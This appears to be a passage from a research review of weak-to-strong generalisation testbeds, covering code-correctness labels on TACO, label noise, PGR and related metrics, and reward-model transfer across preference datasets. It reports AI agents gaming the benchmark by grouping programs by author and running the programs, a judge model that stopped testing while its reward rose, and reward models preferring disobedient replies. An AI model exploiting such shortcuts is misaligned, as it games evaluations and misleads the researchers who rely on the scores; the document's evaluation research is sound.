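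Formal proofs would make a poor testbed if the agents could run Lean, since they could use it to get every label. Researchers could instead show the judge an ordinary written solution and keep its formal version hidden. But the person or model that formalises the solution may repair a mistake while doing so, and Lean would then accept a proof that the written solution doesn't contain. Someone would have to compare the two versions before relying on the label.

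## Code: judging whether a program is correct

In Wen and colleagues' code task, the student reads a programming problem and a proposed program and decides whether the program is correct. Counting final answers, which revealed many labels in the mathematics task, doesn't work on program text. But the labels come from running the programs on tests, and an agent with a computer can do that too.

### From problems to labelled programs

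*TACO* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2023) contains 26,443 programming problems from websites such as Codeforces and CodeChef and from older datasets. Most come with tests, each consisting of an input and the expected output. If a problem asks for the largest number in a list, one test might have the input 3, 9, 4 and the expected output 9.

TACO also includes about 1.5 million human-written solutions, all presumed correct. Models write both the correct and the incorrect programs for the judging task, because if the correct ones came from people and the incorrect ones from a model, a judge could learn to tell human code from model code. Researchers can label the programs much as they label mathematical solutions, except that a program counts as correct if it passes every test. The judge sees the problem and the program, but not the tests.

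### A change in difficulty but not in source

TACO sorts most of its problems into five difficulty levels. The table gives the number of training problems at each level and the percentage of a separate set of 200 problems per level that GPT-4 solved in 2023, with one attempt at each problem.

| Level | Training problems | Solved by GPT-4 | Use in Wen and colleagues' testbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8,904 | 31.5% | Training and in-distribution test |
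| Medium | 3,244 | 19% | Training and in-distribution test |
| Medium-hard | 2,745 | 13% | Out-of-distribution test |
| Hard | 3,162 | 4.5% | Out-of-distribution test |
| Very hard | 2,374 | 2% | Out-of-distribution test |

The chat and mathematics tasks take their out-of-distribution questions from new sources, while the code task keeps the same collection (TACO), format and label meaning. This makes a drop in accuracy easier to interpret, and the setup resembles the situation of a supervisor who can check only the easier work. But any quirk of TACO is likely to be present in both the in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests, so a method that relies on such a quirk can do well on both.

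Training and testing on problems from different sources can reverse the ranking of two methods. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) trained a simple classifier on a coding model's internal activity to predict whether programs were correct. They tested it on contest problems from LiveCodeBench. When trained on other LiveCodeBench problems, the classifier ranked a correct program above an incorrect one 84% of the time. When trained on BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that use software libraries, it did so 70% of the time. The coding model's own confidence, which needs no labelled training data, scored about 82% in both comparisons. Testing on harder TACO problems would not reveal this kind of weakness.

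### How wrong labels limit the ceiling

A program that passes every test may still be wrong. A program that finds the largest number in a list might start with 0 and replace it whenever a larger number appears. This works on 3, 9, 4 but fails if all the numbers are negative. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a subtler case, in which a program must add up the distances from every point in a tree to its root. Walking each path separately is fast enough on a random tree, which is usually shallow, but far too slow on a tree that forms one long chain.

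The TACO paper cites DeepMind's finding that up to 60% of the programs that passed the tests in APPS, an older dataset, were wrong, and that more than 200 tests per problem could reduce that share to about 4%. To add tests, the TACO team had GPT-4 write extra inputs, ran 30 known solutions on each and kept the inputs on which the outputs agreed. The 1,000 problems in TACO's test set have 202 tests on average, but its training problems have only 52.

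Faulty tests cause the opposite error, in which a correct program fails. Some test inputs break the problem's rules, and some tests list only one output when several are valid. About a quarter of the problems that He and colleagues included in their own collection needed a special output check. Some of TACO's faulty tests may come from CodeContests, which contains almost half of TACO's problems and in which *CodeContests+* (2025) found many incorrect tests.

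*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error on programs whose correctness was already known. The last column gives the share of labels that would be wrong if half of the programs were correct.

| Problems | Right programs that pass TACO's tests | Wrong programs that fail them | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output check | 96.5% | 83.7% | 9.9% |
| Custom output check needed | 82.7% | 85.5% | 15.9% |

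A perfect judge would therefore score about 90% on ordinary problems and 84% on the others. The released version of TACO may be worse, because Shi and colleagues first removed tests with invalid inputs (18% of the total) and supplied their own output checks.

The limit can be much lower on hard problems. Suppose models write 1,000 programs for a set of hard problems and only 100 are right. With the error rates for ordinary problems, the tests would give these results:

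| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 right programs | 96 | 4 |
| 900 wrong programs | 147 | 753 |

About 60% of the programs that pass are wrong, because so many programs were wrong to begin with. If the researchers take equal numbers of passing and failing programs, about 30% of all labels will be wrong and a perfect judge will score just under 70%. A ceiling model that is actually right 90% of the time would score about 66%, by the formula for noisy labels in the chat task.

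That formula assumes random errors, but readers would often miss the same bugs that the tests miss. A program with such a bug is labelled correct, so a judge gets credit only by missing the bug. The ceiling model's score may therefore be higher than 66%, but partly because it misses the same bugs as the tests.

Measurements by He and colleagues confirm that labels are less accurate on harder problems. Of GPT-4o's programs that passed TACO's tests, 99.8% were correct at the easiest of four difficulty levels, but only 63% at the hardest. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a much weaker model, the figure fell from 96% to 18%. These levels come from another website and don't match TACO's. The tests also rejected about a quarter of GPT-4o's correct programs at every level. A student's score on the out-of-distribution test could therefore fall even if it judged programs for hard problems just as well as programs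 for easy ones.

Even the official contest verdicts that these studies used as ground truth contain mistakes. *Codehacks* (2025) cites a study of 939 AtCoder contest problems in which extra, randomly generated tests showed that some accepted programs were wrong for 43% of the problems.

### Balancing the labels at each level

Wen and colleagues kept equal numbers of right and wrong programs at every level of difficulty. If they had balanced only the dataset as a whole, a judge could have beaten chance by estimating the difficulty from the problem statement, without reading the program. For example, suppose a dataset has equal numbers of programs for easy and medium problems, and 70% of the programs for easy problems are right but only 30% of those for medium problems. Half of all the programs are right, but a judge could score 70% by answering "correct" for every easy problem and "incorrect"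 for every medium one.

Models learn to exploit uneven labels. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge programs, 85% of which were wrong. When they rewarded it only for correct verdicts, the reward rose during training, but its accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The model almost stopped testing the programs, and its tool calls fell from about five per attempt to fewer than one.

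Balancing within five broad difficulty levels still leaves differences between individual problems. For example, models may solve one easy problem twice as often as another. Campos and colleagues found that predictors of correctness rely heavily on such differences. When they changed the programming language between training and testing, the predictors ranked correct programs above incorrect ones 67% to 81% of the time across all problems, but only 58% to 64% among programs for the same problem. Most of the predictors' apparent skill came from recognising problems that the model tends to fail.

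Keeping equal numbers of right and wrong programs for each problem would remove this shortcut. But researchers would have to drop every problem that all of the models solved or none of them did, including many of the hardest.

### Recognising the author

Wen and colleagues also took programs from many language models. If all the programs came from one model, a judge might learn patterns particular to that model's code instead of what makes a program correct, and then do badly on other models' code.

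A judge's accuracy varies with which model wrote the program. In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to pick the correct one of two programs without running either. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about 90% of the time on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 73% of the time on its own. The two models' programs covered somewhat different sets of problems, which may explain part of the gap.

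However, using programs from several authors creates a new shortcut if some are better programmers than others. Wen and colleagues' agents exploited it by grouping the programs by author. The following invented example has four authors with 100 programs each.

| Author | Right programs | Answer given for all 100 | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | Correct | 80 |
| B | 60 | Correct | 60 |
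| C | 40 | Incorrect | 60 |
| D | 20 | Incorrect | 80 |
| **Total** | **200 of 400** | | **280 of 400** |

The labels are evenly split overall, but identifying each program's author is enough to score 70%. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, that is a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.5. Pass rates also differ between real authors. Of the programs that Campos and colleagues collected for LiveCodeBench, 80% of those by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b passed the tests, compared with 55% of those by Qwen3-Coder-30B.

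An agent can find out which authors are good without the answer key, by running a sample of each author's programs or averaging the teacher's labels for each author. If the teacher's labels are 60% accurate on both correct and incorrect programs, the teacher will call 56% of author A's programs correct and 44% of author D's. Over thousands of programs that difference is easy to see, even though each label is unreliable.

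Testing on harder problems is unlikely to catch this, because a model that writes better programs for easy problems usually writes better ones for hard problems too. Testing on programs by new authors would be much more informative.

Researchers could also balance the labels within each author's work. In the example, this would keep 40 programs each by A and D and 80 each by B and C, or 240 of the 400. On very hard problems, a weak author may have almost no correct programs to keep. The tests are also least reliable there, as the 18% figure for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B shows, so keeping more of a weak author's passing programs could add many wrong labels. Rewriting all the programs in a uniform style would discard less data, but an author's choice of algorithm might still be recognisable.

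Knowing that one system is more reliable than another is useful to a real supervisor, but it doesn't show whether a particular program works, and it doesn't help when all the work comes from a single system.

### Running the program

The agents' most direct trick was to write tests for the programs and run them, which is good practice for anyone checking code. For example, a programmer might write a slow but simple solution to the same problem, generate many small inputs and look for one on which the two programs disagree.

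Anthropic nevertheless disqualified the entry, as it did the one that counted answers. The programs stand in for work that nobody can check directly, so a score from running them does not measure learning from a weak teacher.

How much a judge gains from running code depends on how well it can test. Deng and colleagues built USACO-Judge, a set of 900 programs by people and models for problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad. They compared the same models with and without a sandbox for running code:

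| Model | Easy: reading only | Easy: running code | Hard: reading only | Hard: running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.4% | 85.6% | 64.6% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74.9% | 96.3% | 68.7% | 77.6% |

Two thirds of the programs are wrong, so always answering "incorrect" would score 67%. The sandbox helped both models greatly on easy problems but barely helped Qwen on hard ones, where a bug may appear only on an unusual input. After Deng and colleagues trained the Qwen model to search for such inputs, it scored 94.2% on easy problems and 84.5% on hard ones.

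A few test results help reviewers much less when they can't choose the inputs. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, showed model reviewers what short programs returned on the examples in the problem statement. This reduced the share of correct programs they rejected by 1.5 percentage points, but there was no clear effect after Farrag corrected faulty labels.

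The rules of a code testbed therefore have to specify how agents may use tools. A ban on running code would be impractical, since agents must run code to train the student. A rule against running the programs in the dataset is clearer, but someone has to check the agents' logs to enforce it. Even if the researchers hid the test programs, as in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's follow-up study, the agents could still run and relabel the training programs unless the researchers also controlled the training labels.

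Researchers could also ask a question that ordinary tests can't settle. For instance, they could plant a back door that opens only for one password, then ask whether the program contains a back door. They would know the answer, but random inputs would almost never trigger it. Such a question is also closer to the worry about a million lines of AI-written code, which could pass its tests and still be unsafe to run.

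### How well models judge code by reading it

Models have improved quickly at judging short programs. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 52% and 78% when asked only for a verdict on programs from HumanEval, a set of simple Python tasks. In November 2026, Farrag tested six small current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on programs from HumanEval and similar sets. The models accepted about 1% of the wrong programs and rejected 10.6% of the right ones.

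The table compares this with other recent results. Where possible, each score is the average of a model's accuracy on correct programs and its accuracy on incorrect ones, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Programs | Task | Score without running code | Score for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs (Farrag) | Right or wrong | 94% on average for six small models | 50% |
| USACO-Judge, easy (Deng and colleagues) | Right or wrong | 94.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 | 67% if always "incorrect" |
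| USACO-Judge, hard (Deng and colleagues) | Right or wrong | 82.4% for Claude Opus 4.8; 90.8% for the best model | 67% if always "incorrect" |
| CodeJudgeBench (Jiang and colleagues) | Pick the right one of two | 82% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best in 2025 | 50% |
| LiveCodeBench (Campos and colleagues) | Right or wrong, in one word | 74% for Qwen3-Coder-30B; 63% for gpt-oss-20b | 50% |
| BigCodeBench (Campos and colleagues) | Right or wrong, in one word | 58% for Qwen3-Coder-30B; 62% for gpt-oss-20b | 50% |

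The low scores in the last two rows come from models that were much smaller than the best ones on USACO-Judge and had to answer without first working through the program. Jiang and colleagues found that reasoning made a large difference. Most of the models that didn't reason at length scored below 60% on their benchmark, while Qwen3-8B, a small model that did, scored 71% on the same kind of question. The student in Wen and colleagues' study is smaller still, and they report that without training it was much worse at judging code than mathematics.

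For the strongest judges, errors in the labels are becoming the main obstacle. Farrag checked the programs that the reviewers had rejected and eventually found defects in 79 of the 424 supposedly correct programs, all of which had passed an audit with the best public tests available. Some failed only on extreme numbers. One round of checks confirmed 39 new defects, and a reviewer had already correctly identified 29 of them. Correcting the labels reduced the share of correct programs rejected from 10.6% to 3.7%, so many of the reviewers' apparent mistakes were accurate criticisms.

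The audit also found that the released code for one of the benchmarks defined the tests but never ran them, so it accepted every program that loaded, including 252 with deliberate bugs.

Deng and colleagues took more care with the labels for USACO-Judge. Experienced programmers wrote an input check for every problem and custom output checks for the six problems with several valid answers. The team reran every program on the official tests and kept it only if it got its original score. If a model later found a valid input that broke an accepted program, they counted that program as wrong. This is feasible for 39 problems but would take a great deal of work for the thousands in TACO.

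## Training on one preference dataset and testing on another

In Wen and colleagues' code task, only the difficulty of the problems changes between training and testing. In May 2026, Le and colleagues changed the whole dataset, training reward models on one set of preferences and testing them on others meant to capture the same quality. The students usually beat their teachers on the new data too, but they fell much further short of a strong model trained on correct labels for that data. Most of this shortfall remained when the strong model learned from correct labels on the old dataset, so the weak teacher accounted for only a small part of it.

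### The datasets, models and methods

Three of the datasets are about helpfulness: Anthropic Helpful, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer3, which Wen and colleagues also used for their chat task. The other three are about harmlessness: Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL. A model trained on one helpfulness dataset was tested on the other two, and likewise for harmlessness.

Le and colleagues followed the usual weak-to-strong procedure on each dataset. The teacher was a one-billion-parameter Llama model in one series of experiments and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model in another, and the student was an eight-billion-parameter model from the same family. Six datasets and two model families give 12 students for each training method and 24 tests on new data. The test sets have between 915 and 2,332 pairs, and each score is the average of three runs.

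The study compares plain training on the teacher's labels with three other methods: the confidence loss from OpenAI's 2023 study, SEAM, and ANCHOR, the team's own method. In SEAM, the strong model writes reasons based on general principles, and the weak model then chooses the label. The table gives the accuracy of the Llama models after training on HelpSteer3.

| | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
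|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 74.03% | 52.96% | 63.89% |
| Student, plain training | 75.74% | 54.42% | 68.69% |
| Student, confidence loss | 71.91% | 61.02% | 71.53% |
| Student, SEAM | 58.36% | 62.91% | 70.14% |
| Student, ANCHOR | 77.60% | 61.15% | 71.82% |
| Strong model, correct HelpSteer3 labels | 79.34% | 60.98% | 73.50% |
| Strong model, correct labels from the dataset in that column | 79.34% | 72.64% | 77.31% |

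A researcher who tested only on HelpSteer3 would prefer plain training to the confidence loss and reject SEAM. But on Anthropic Helpful, SEAM did best of the four methods and plain training did worst, scoring barely above guessing.

Some students did very well on the dataset they were trained on but no better than their teachers on other datasets. After plain training on Anthropic Harmless, the Llama student scored 73.1%, above both its teacher (70.0%) and its ceiling (72.5%). On RAIL it scored 88.5%, the same as its teacher.

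With plain training, though, students beat their teachers in 22 of the 24 tests on new data, and in the other two they tied or fell 0.04 points behind. Their average gain over their teachers was 2.4 points, compared with 1.2 on the students' own datasets, because the change of dataset hurt the teachers even more than the students. The evidence that these students transfer poorly therefore comes almost entirely from comparing them with strong ceilings rather than with their teachers.

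### Three measures in place of one ratio

Le and colleagues report three measures alongside PGR, all in percentage points. The confidence-loss student in the table, tested on Anthropic Helpful, illustrates them.

- The raw gain is the student's score minus the teacher's on the dataset they trained on: 71.91 − 74.03 = −2.12.
- The out-of-distribution gain is the same difference on a new dataset: 61.02 − 52.96 = 8.06.
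- The net transfer score is the out-of-distribution gain minus any loss on the original dataset: 8.06 − 2.12 = 5.94. If the student did at least as well as its teacher on the original dataset, nothing is subtracted.

The net transfer score penalises methods that do better on new data only by forgetting what the teacher taught. SEAM gained 9.95 points on Anthropic Helpful but lost 15.67 on HelpSteer3, so its net transfer score is −5.72. Whether this penalty is fair depends on how people will use the reward model. Someone who needs it only for data like Anthropic Helpful would still choose SEAM, which was the most accurate student on that dataset.

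All three measures use the teacher as the baseline, and a teacher can do so badly on new data that beating it means little. On Anthropic Helpful, the Llama teacher scored only three points above chance, so the ANCHOR student's 8.19-point gain brought its score to just 61%.

### When the teacher and the ceiling are nearly level

PGR is meant to put a gain in proportion, but it breaks down when the teacher does almost as well as the ceiling. The clearest case in the study is the Qwen family trained and tested on PKU-SafeRLHF. The teacher scored 87.97%, the ceiling 88.05% and the ANCHOR student 90.18%:

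PGR = (90.18 − 87.97) / (88.05 − 87.97) = 2.21 / 0.08 ≈ 27.6

Le and colleagues list this as a PGR of 2,700%. The test set has 1,222 pairs, so the 0.08-point gap between the teacher and the ceiling model is one pair, and the student's gain over the teacher is 27 pairs. If the ceiling model had made two more mistakes, it would have scored one pair below the teacher, and the same student would have had a PGR of −2,700%. The teacher's and ceiling model's scores varied by almost half a point between training runs, several times the gap between them.

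The SEAM student in the same setting had the highest PGR in the study, 4,200%. On new data, it did worse than its teacher, by 8.49 points on Anthropic Harmless and 2.67 on RAIL.

On new data, PGR can also reverse the order of the methods. The Qwen teacher trained on HelpSteer3 scored 59.43% on Anthropic Helpful, while the strong model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels scored 58.40%. Dividing by this negative gap would give a PGR of about −800% for the SEAM student, which scored 67.63%, and about 250% for the ANCHOR student, which scored 56.82%. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid whenever the weak model beats the ceiling.

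Even with a wide gap, PGR can give the teacher credit for what the student could already do. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, avoid this by measuring from the strong model's own score before training:

recovery = (student after training − student before training) / (ceiling − student before training)

In one experiment, a one-billion-parameter model scored 43.1% on a group of multiple-choice tests and labelled questions for a 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model scored 73.8% before training, 74.7% after plain training on the weak labels and 81.2% after training on correct ones. The usual PGR formula would give plain training 83%, only slightly more than the 81% it would give the untrained model. The recovery measure gives plain training 12%.

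*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) also compares the student with the strong model trained directly on the limited set of correct labels that would otherwise train the teacher. If that model beats the student, a developer has no reason to use the teacher.

Any of these ratios can mislead on its own. The recovery measure also becomes unstable when training on correct labels barely helps. Papers should report the accuracies, as Le and colleagues do, so that readers can calculate the gap.

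### Ceilings on new data

The last two rows of the Llama table give two different ceilings. Both are scores of the strong model trained on correct labels, but in one row the labels come from the old dataset (HelpSteer3) and in the other from the dataset used for the test. With these two models, researchers can split a student's shortfall into two parts:

1. the difference between the model trained on the new dataset and the one trained on the old dataset, which is the cost of changing datasets
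2. the difference between the model trained on the old dataset and the student, which is the cost of weak labels

On Anthropic Helpful, the plainly trained Llama student scored 54.42%, 18.22 points below the model trained on that dataset (72.64%). Changing datasets accounts for 11.66 of those points and weak labels for 6.56.

This is one of the worst cases for weak labels. Averaged over all 24 tests on new data, plain training fell 6.37 points short, of which 5.22 came from changing datasets and only 1.15 from weak labels. Correct labels on the old dataset would have left more than four fifths of the shortfall. In nine of the 24 tests, the student did better than the strong model trained on correct labels from the old dataset. This may be because the model trained on correct labels had learned more of the old labellers' habits.

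Other work with correct labels also supports this. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) trained ordinary reward models on three preference datasets, including Anthropic's and UltraFeedback. For most test sets, the model trained on the same dataset did best. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) suggests a reason. It trained a simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested all four models on UltraFeedback. Accuracy depended partly on how well the training pairs covered the kinds of comparison in the test.

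The average combines two very different results: changing datasets lowered accuracy by 8.4 points for helpfulness but only 2.0 for harmlessness (calculated from the study's accuracy table). The harmlessness drop is small because of an oddity in PKU-SafeRLHF. On its test set, the Llama model trained on RAIL's correct labels scored 96.5%, while the one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's own correct labels scored 89.3%. The Qwen models showed the same pattern. PKU-SafeRLHF's training labels may be noisier than its test labels, or the distinction may be clearer in RAIL's examples. Either way, training a model on the same dataset used to test it doesn't always produce its highest possible score.

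That ceiling can also be too high to be a fair target, since part of the 5.22 points may come from knowing the new labellers' habits rather than from better judgment.

Readers can interpret an out-of-distribution PGR only if they know which ceiling it uses. The ANCHOR student's 8.19-point gain on Anthropic Helpful gives a PGR of 102% with the model trained on HelpSteer3 as the ceiling, and 42% with the model trained on Anthropic Helpful. The first figure implies that weak labels did not hurt the student's performance, while the second implies that the student closed less than half of the gap to the ceiling. Both PGRs use ceiling scores from Anthropic Helpful, the same test used for the student. Using the ceiling's 79.34% score on HelpSteer3 instead would mix results from two tests, and any difference in difficulty would look like a failure of the student.

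### ANCHOR

Le and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning damages general knowledge the strong model had before training. As the student learns to match the teacher's labels on one dataset, its internal activity may shift towards features that matter only there. ANCHOR discourages this by comparing the student with a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning. For each word-piece of a reply, it measures how far the student's activity in the last layer has moved from the copy's. Training then minimises

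ordinary loss + λ × average squared difference,

where λ determines how strongly the copy holds the student back. Developers discard the copy after training, so the finished reward model runs as fast as any other. In one measured run, training took 14% longer.

ANCHOR reduced the average shortfall on new data from 6.37 points to 5.45, and the part due to weak labels from 1.15 to 0.23. It could do little about the part due to changing datasets, which remains even with correct labels. Although ANCHOR removed most of the shortfall due to weak labels, the students became only about one point more accurate on new data.

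The team counts ANCHOR as best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. This counts many successes twice, because it includes both the out-of-distribution gain and the net transfer score, which are identical for any student that did at least as well as its teacher on the original dataset. Across the 24 tests on new data, the ANCHOR student came closest to the ceiling in 11, SEAM in 7, plain training in 4 and the confidence loss in 2.

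The team also tried gentler ways of limiting the training, including stopping early, training fewer parameters, and moving the finished student partway back towards the original model. In the Llama experiment on HelpSteer3, all of these improved transfer, but none matched ANCHOR overall. A penalty on changes to the model's parameters came closest. It gained more than ANCHOR on UltraFeedback (9.03 points against 7.93) but much less on Anthropic Helpful (4.16 against 8.19).

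The strength λ controls how closely the student is held to the original, and the weakest of the three values the team tried worked best. They chose it by accuracy on held-out HelpSteer3 data and then kept it for every other dataset and for Qwen. This is good practice, but ANCHOR's largest improvement over plain training, from 54.42% to 61.15% on Anthropic Helpful, came in the setting they had used to choose λ.

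The method made transfer worse in at least one case. After training on HelpSteer3 with the method, the Qwen student scored 2.61 points below its teacher on Anthropic Helpful, whereas a student given plain training almost matched the teacher. Changing λ or the layer did not fix this. Training on correct HelpSteer3 labels also produced a model worse than the teacher on Anthropic Helpful, so the two datasets may reflect different preferences.

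As a small step towards real use, Le and colleagues had the Llama reward models pick the best of four replies to prompts from UltraFeedback. The models trained with ANCHOR on HelpSteer3 picked correctly 48.9% of the time, compared with 45.2% for plain training. The team did not use the reward models to train a chat model.

### When the teacher labels unfamiliar data

In all these experiments, the teacher labels data like the data it learned from, and only the test data differs. A human supervisor may have to label unfamiliar data, such as when a radiologist who knows one type of scanner labels images from another, and this makes the labels less reliable. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) therefore train the student on data that differs from the teacher's training data.

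| | Correct labels come from | Student learns the teacher's labels on | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Dataset A, for the teacher | Dataset A | Dataset B |
| Jeon and colleagues | Dataset A, for the teacher | Dataset B | Dataset B |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues | Dataset A, for a filter that checks the teacher | Dataset B | Dataset B |

Jeon and colleagues first used photographs. The teacher was AlexNet, as in OpenAI's image experiment, and had been trained on clean pictures. It then labelled pictures that had been corrupted in one of 19 ways, such as with fog, blur or digital noise, and a stronger image model, the student, was trained on those labels. The student did worse than the teacher on 11 of the 19 corruptions.

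The count of 11 comes from averaging two versions of the experiment, which differed in how the team prepared the teacher. The student did worse than the teacher on 6 corruptions in the first version and 14 in the second. Most of these differences in accuracy were small. On glass blur, the worst case, the student scored 7.8% and the teacher 9.6% in the second version, while the ceiling was 31.8%. The teacher was wrong on about nine pictures in ten, which left the student very little to learn from. Still, the results show that an approach that recovered well over half of the gap on clean pictures can recover none of it on pictures that are unfamiliar to the teacher.

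Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several teachers and lets the student learn how much to trust each one:

1. Train several copies of the weak model with different random seeds, and have each label the new data.
2. Train the student only on examples where all the teachers agree, giving each teacher equal weight.
3. Continue on all the examples, adjusting the student and the teachers' weights in turn. The weights always add up to 1.

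The second step prevents an untrained student from favouring whichever teacher happens to agree with it. By the end, the student usually gave the most weight to the teacher that was most accurate on the new data, although it was given no correct labels. The team's explanation depends on the teachers' average verdict being close to the best teacher's. If most of the teachers share a mistake, RAVEN cannot detect it.

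| Task | Plain training | RAVEN, three teachers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs from new cameras, hospitals or dates (accuracy) | 46.8% | 51.5% | about 81% |
| Mood of reviews by new reviewers, Llama models (accuracy) | 68.6% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| Harmless replies, with teachers trained on helpfulness (win rate) | 61.4% | 64.0% | 67.0% |

The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's reply to one from before training. RAVEN helped on all three tasks and nearly closed the gap on reviews. Part of the improvement comes from having three teachers, since a student that weighted them equally scored 49.7% on the photographs. The team's headline improvements of 30% or more are relative changes in PGR. On photographs, for example, PGR rose from 10.4% with equally weighted teachers to 16.1%, which the team reports as a 55% improvement. The team also doubts that copies of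 one model with different seeds are as varied as human experts.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept one teacher and discarded its doubtful labels. They trained a small network on questions from MMLU, which has correct answers, to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether an answer was right. They then applied the network to five other multiple-choice datasets and gave the student only the answers it rated most likely to be right. In the experiment where plain training had a recovery of 12%, filtering raised it to 96%. In five of eight teacher-student pairings, the filtered labels worked as well as correct ones, and in one they worked significantly better. The filter became less reliable when the form of the answer also changed, for example from multiple choice to chess moves.

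### Shifts designed to reveal a failure

Researchers can also design a shift between training and test data to test a particular suspicion. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 such shifts for reward models in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. They used only correct labels and no weak teacher, so their results concern only the effect of changing datasets.

Some of the changes between training and test data are just large. A 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to compare answers to Python programming problems chose the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. Other changes are designed to reveal a specific mistake. In one, the instruction includes an offer of $100 if the model disobeys, and models that had transferred well across the large changes often preferred the disobedient reply.

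Clymer and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned to judge whether a reply follows the instructions. The models' choices were closer to a much simpler rule of preferring the reply to which the original language model assigns a higher probability. Across all the changes, the trained model agreed with that rule on 70% of the pairs and with the correct answer on 66%. Large changes alone did not reveal this, because good replies are usually also probable.

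The team's measures deal with two problems that arise with PGR. If *S* is the reward model's accuracy on the new data, *Z* the accuracy of always picking the more probable reply and *T* the best accuracy from training on the new data itself, then

differential elicitation = (*S* − *Z*) / *T*.

The metric subtracts what the model could do without training and divides by *T*, a ceiling measured on the new data. Because it doesn't divide by the gap, it can't become extremely large when the gap is small. For some datasets, the team also removed telltale features before measuring *T*, so that a model couldn't reach a high ceiling by learning a quirk of the test.

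They then chose 15 of the 69 changes as a benchmark and compared several training methods on it:

| | Accuracy when trained and tested on the same data | Differential elicitation on new data (about 48% possible) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94% | 4% |
| Mass Mean Shift | 86% | 12% |

Mass Mean Shift finds a direction in the model's internal activity that separates good replies from bad ones, and alters much less of the model than fine-tuning. The reversal fits Le and colleagues' suspicion that heavy training on one dataset harms transfer. However, the team picked the 15 changes partly because ordinary fine-tuning did badly on them, which puts fine-tuning at a disadvantage. On the full set of large changes the two methods did equally well, and on the probing changes Mass Mean Shift led by 14% to 9%. Even on the benchmark, Mass Mean Shift was close to guessing or worse on 6 of the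 15 changes.

One GENIES rule limits a method to looking at one test example at a time, so it can't count answers or group programs by author. This rule would have helped Wen and colleagues.

### What a change of dataset mixes together

Each change in GENIES tests one suspicion, whereas two existing preference datasets differ in many ways at once. Le and colleagues measured some of these differences. Lengths are average numbers of tokens, the word-pieces a model reads.

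| Dataset | Prompt length | Length of preferred reply | Preferred reply is the longer one | Basis of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 162 | 56 | 59% | People chose one of two replies |
| HelpSteer3 | 565 | 389 | 56% | Several people graded how much better one reply was |
| UltraFeedback | 182 | 275 | 56% | GPT-4 scored several qualities |
| Anthropic Harmless | 149 | 38 | 43% | People chose one of two replies |
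| PKU-SafeRLHF | 61 | 82 | 38% | Which reply is safer |
| RAIL | 137 | 47 | 34% | Several criteria for responsible AI |

Anthropic Helpful has shorter prompts and much shorter replies than HelpSteer3, and it used different labellers and a different way of choosing the better reply. Performance fell more when a student trained on HelpSteer3 was tested on Anthropic Helpful than in almost any other change of dataset. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't show which of these differences was responsible, and that they have not shown drift in the model's internal activity to be the only cause. Other features hardly change between datasets. For example, labellers preferred the longer reply slightly more often in all three helpfulness datasets, so training on one and testing on another might not reveal that a student had learned to favour length.

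Changes in labelling policy need particular care, because a student can lose points without making a mistake. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares what three collections of human preferences reward. Labellers in two of them favoured politer replies, while votes from a public chatbot arena showed almost no such preference. The arena votes also showed little preference for less harmful replies. A student trained on one of the first two datasets would lose points on the arena data for judgements that its own labellers would have marked correct.

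A policy can also be too vague to learn. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, found quality problems and no adequate concept of what counts as harmless. This may be one reason even the strong models trained on Anthropic Harmless scored only about 73% on it, compared with roughly 90% for PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL.

To measure the effect of policy alone, researchers could keep the prompts and replies the same and change only the labels. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) provides suitable data because its labellers judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately for the same material. A student could train on one set of labels and be tested on the other. Researchers could then have one group of labellers apply the same guidelines to pairs from several datasets, which would show how much of the loss comes from the prompts and reply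 style.

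## Tests with misleading features, uneven labels and unanswerable questions

A weak teacher's labels are one substitute for correct ones, but two other approaches use no labels for the hard questions. Easy-to-hard generalisation trains a model on questions people can label, in the hope that the training carries over to questions they can't. Unsupervised elicitation searches for answers that are consistent according to the model. On standard datasets, both performed almost as well as training on correct labels.

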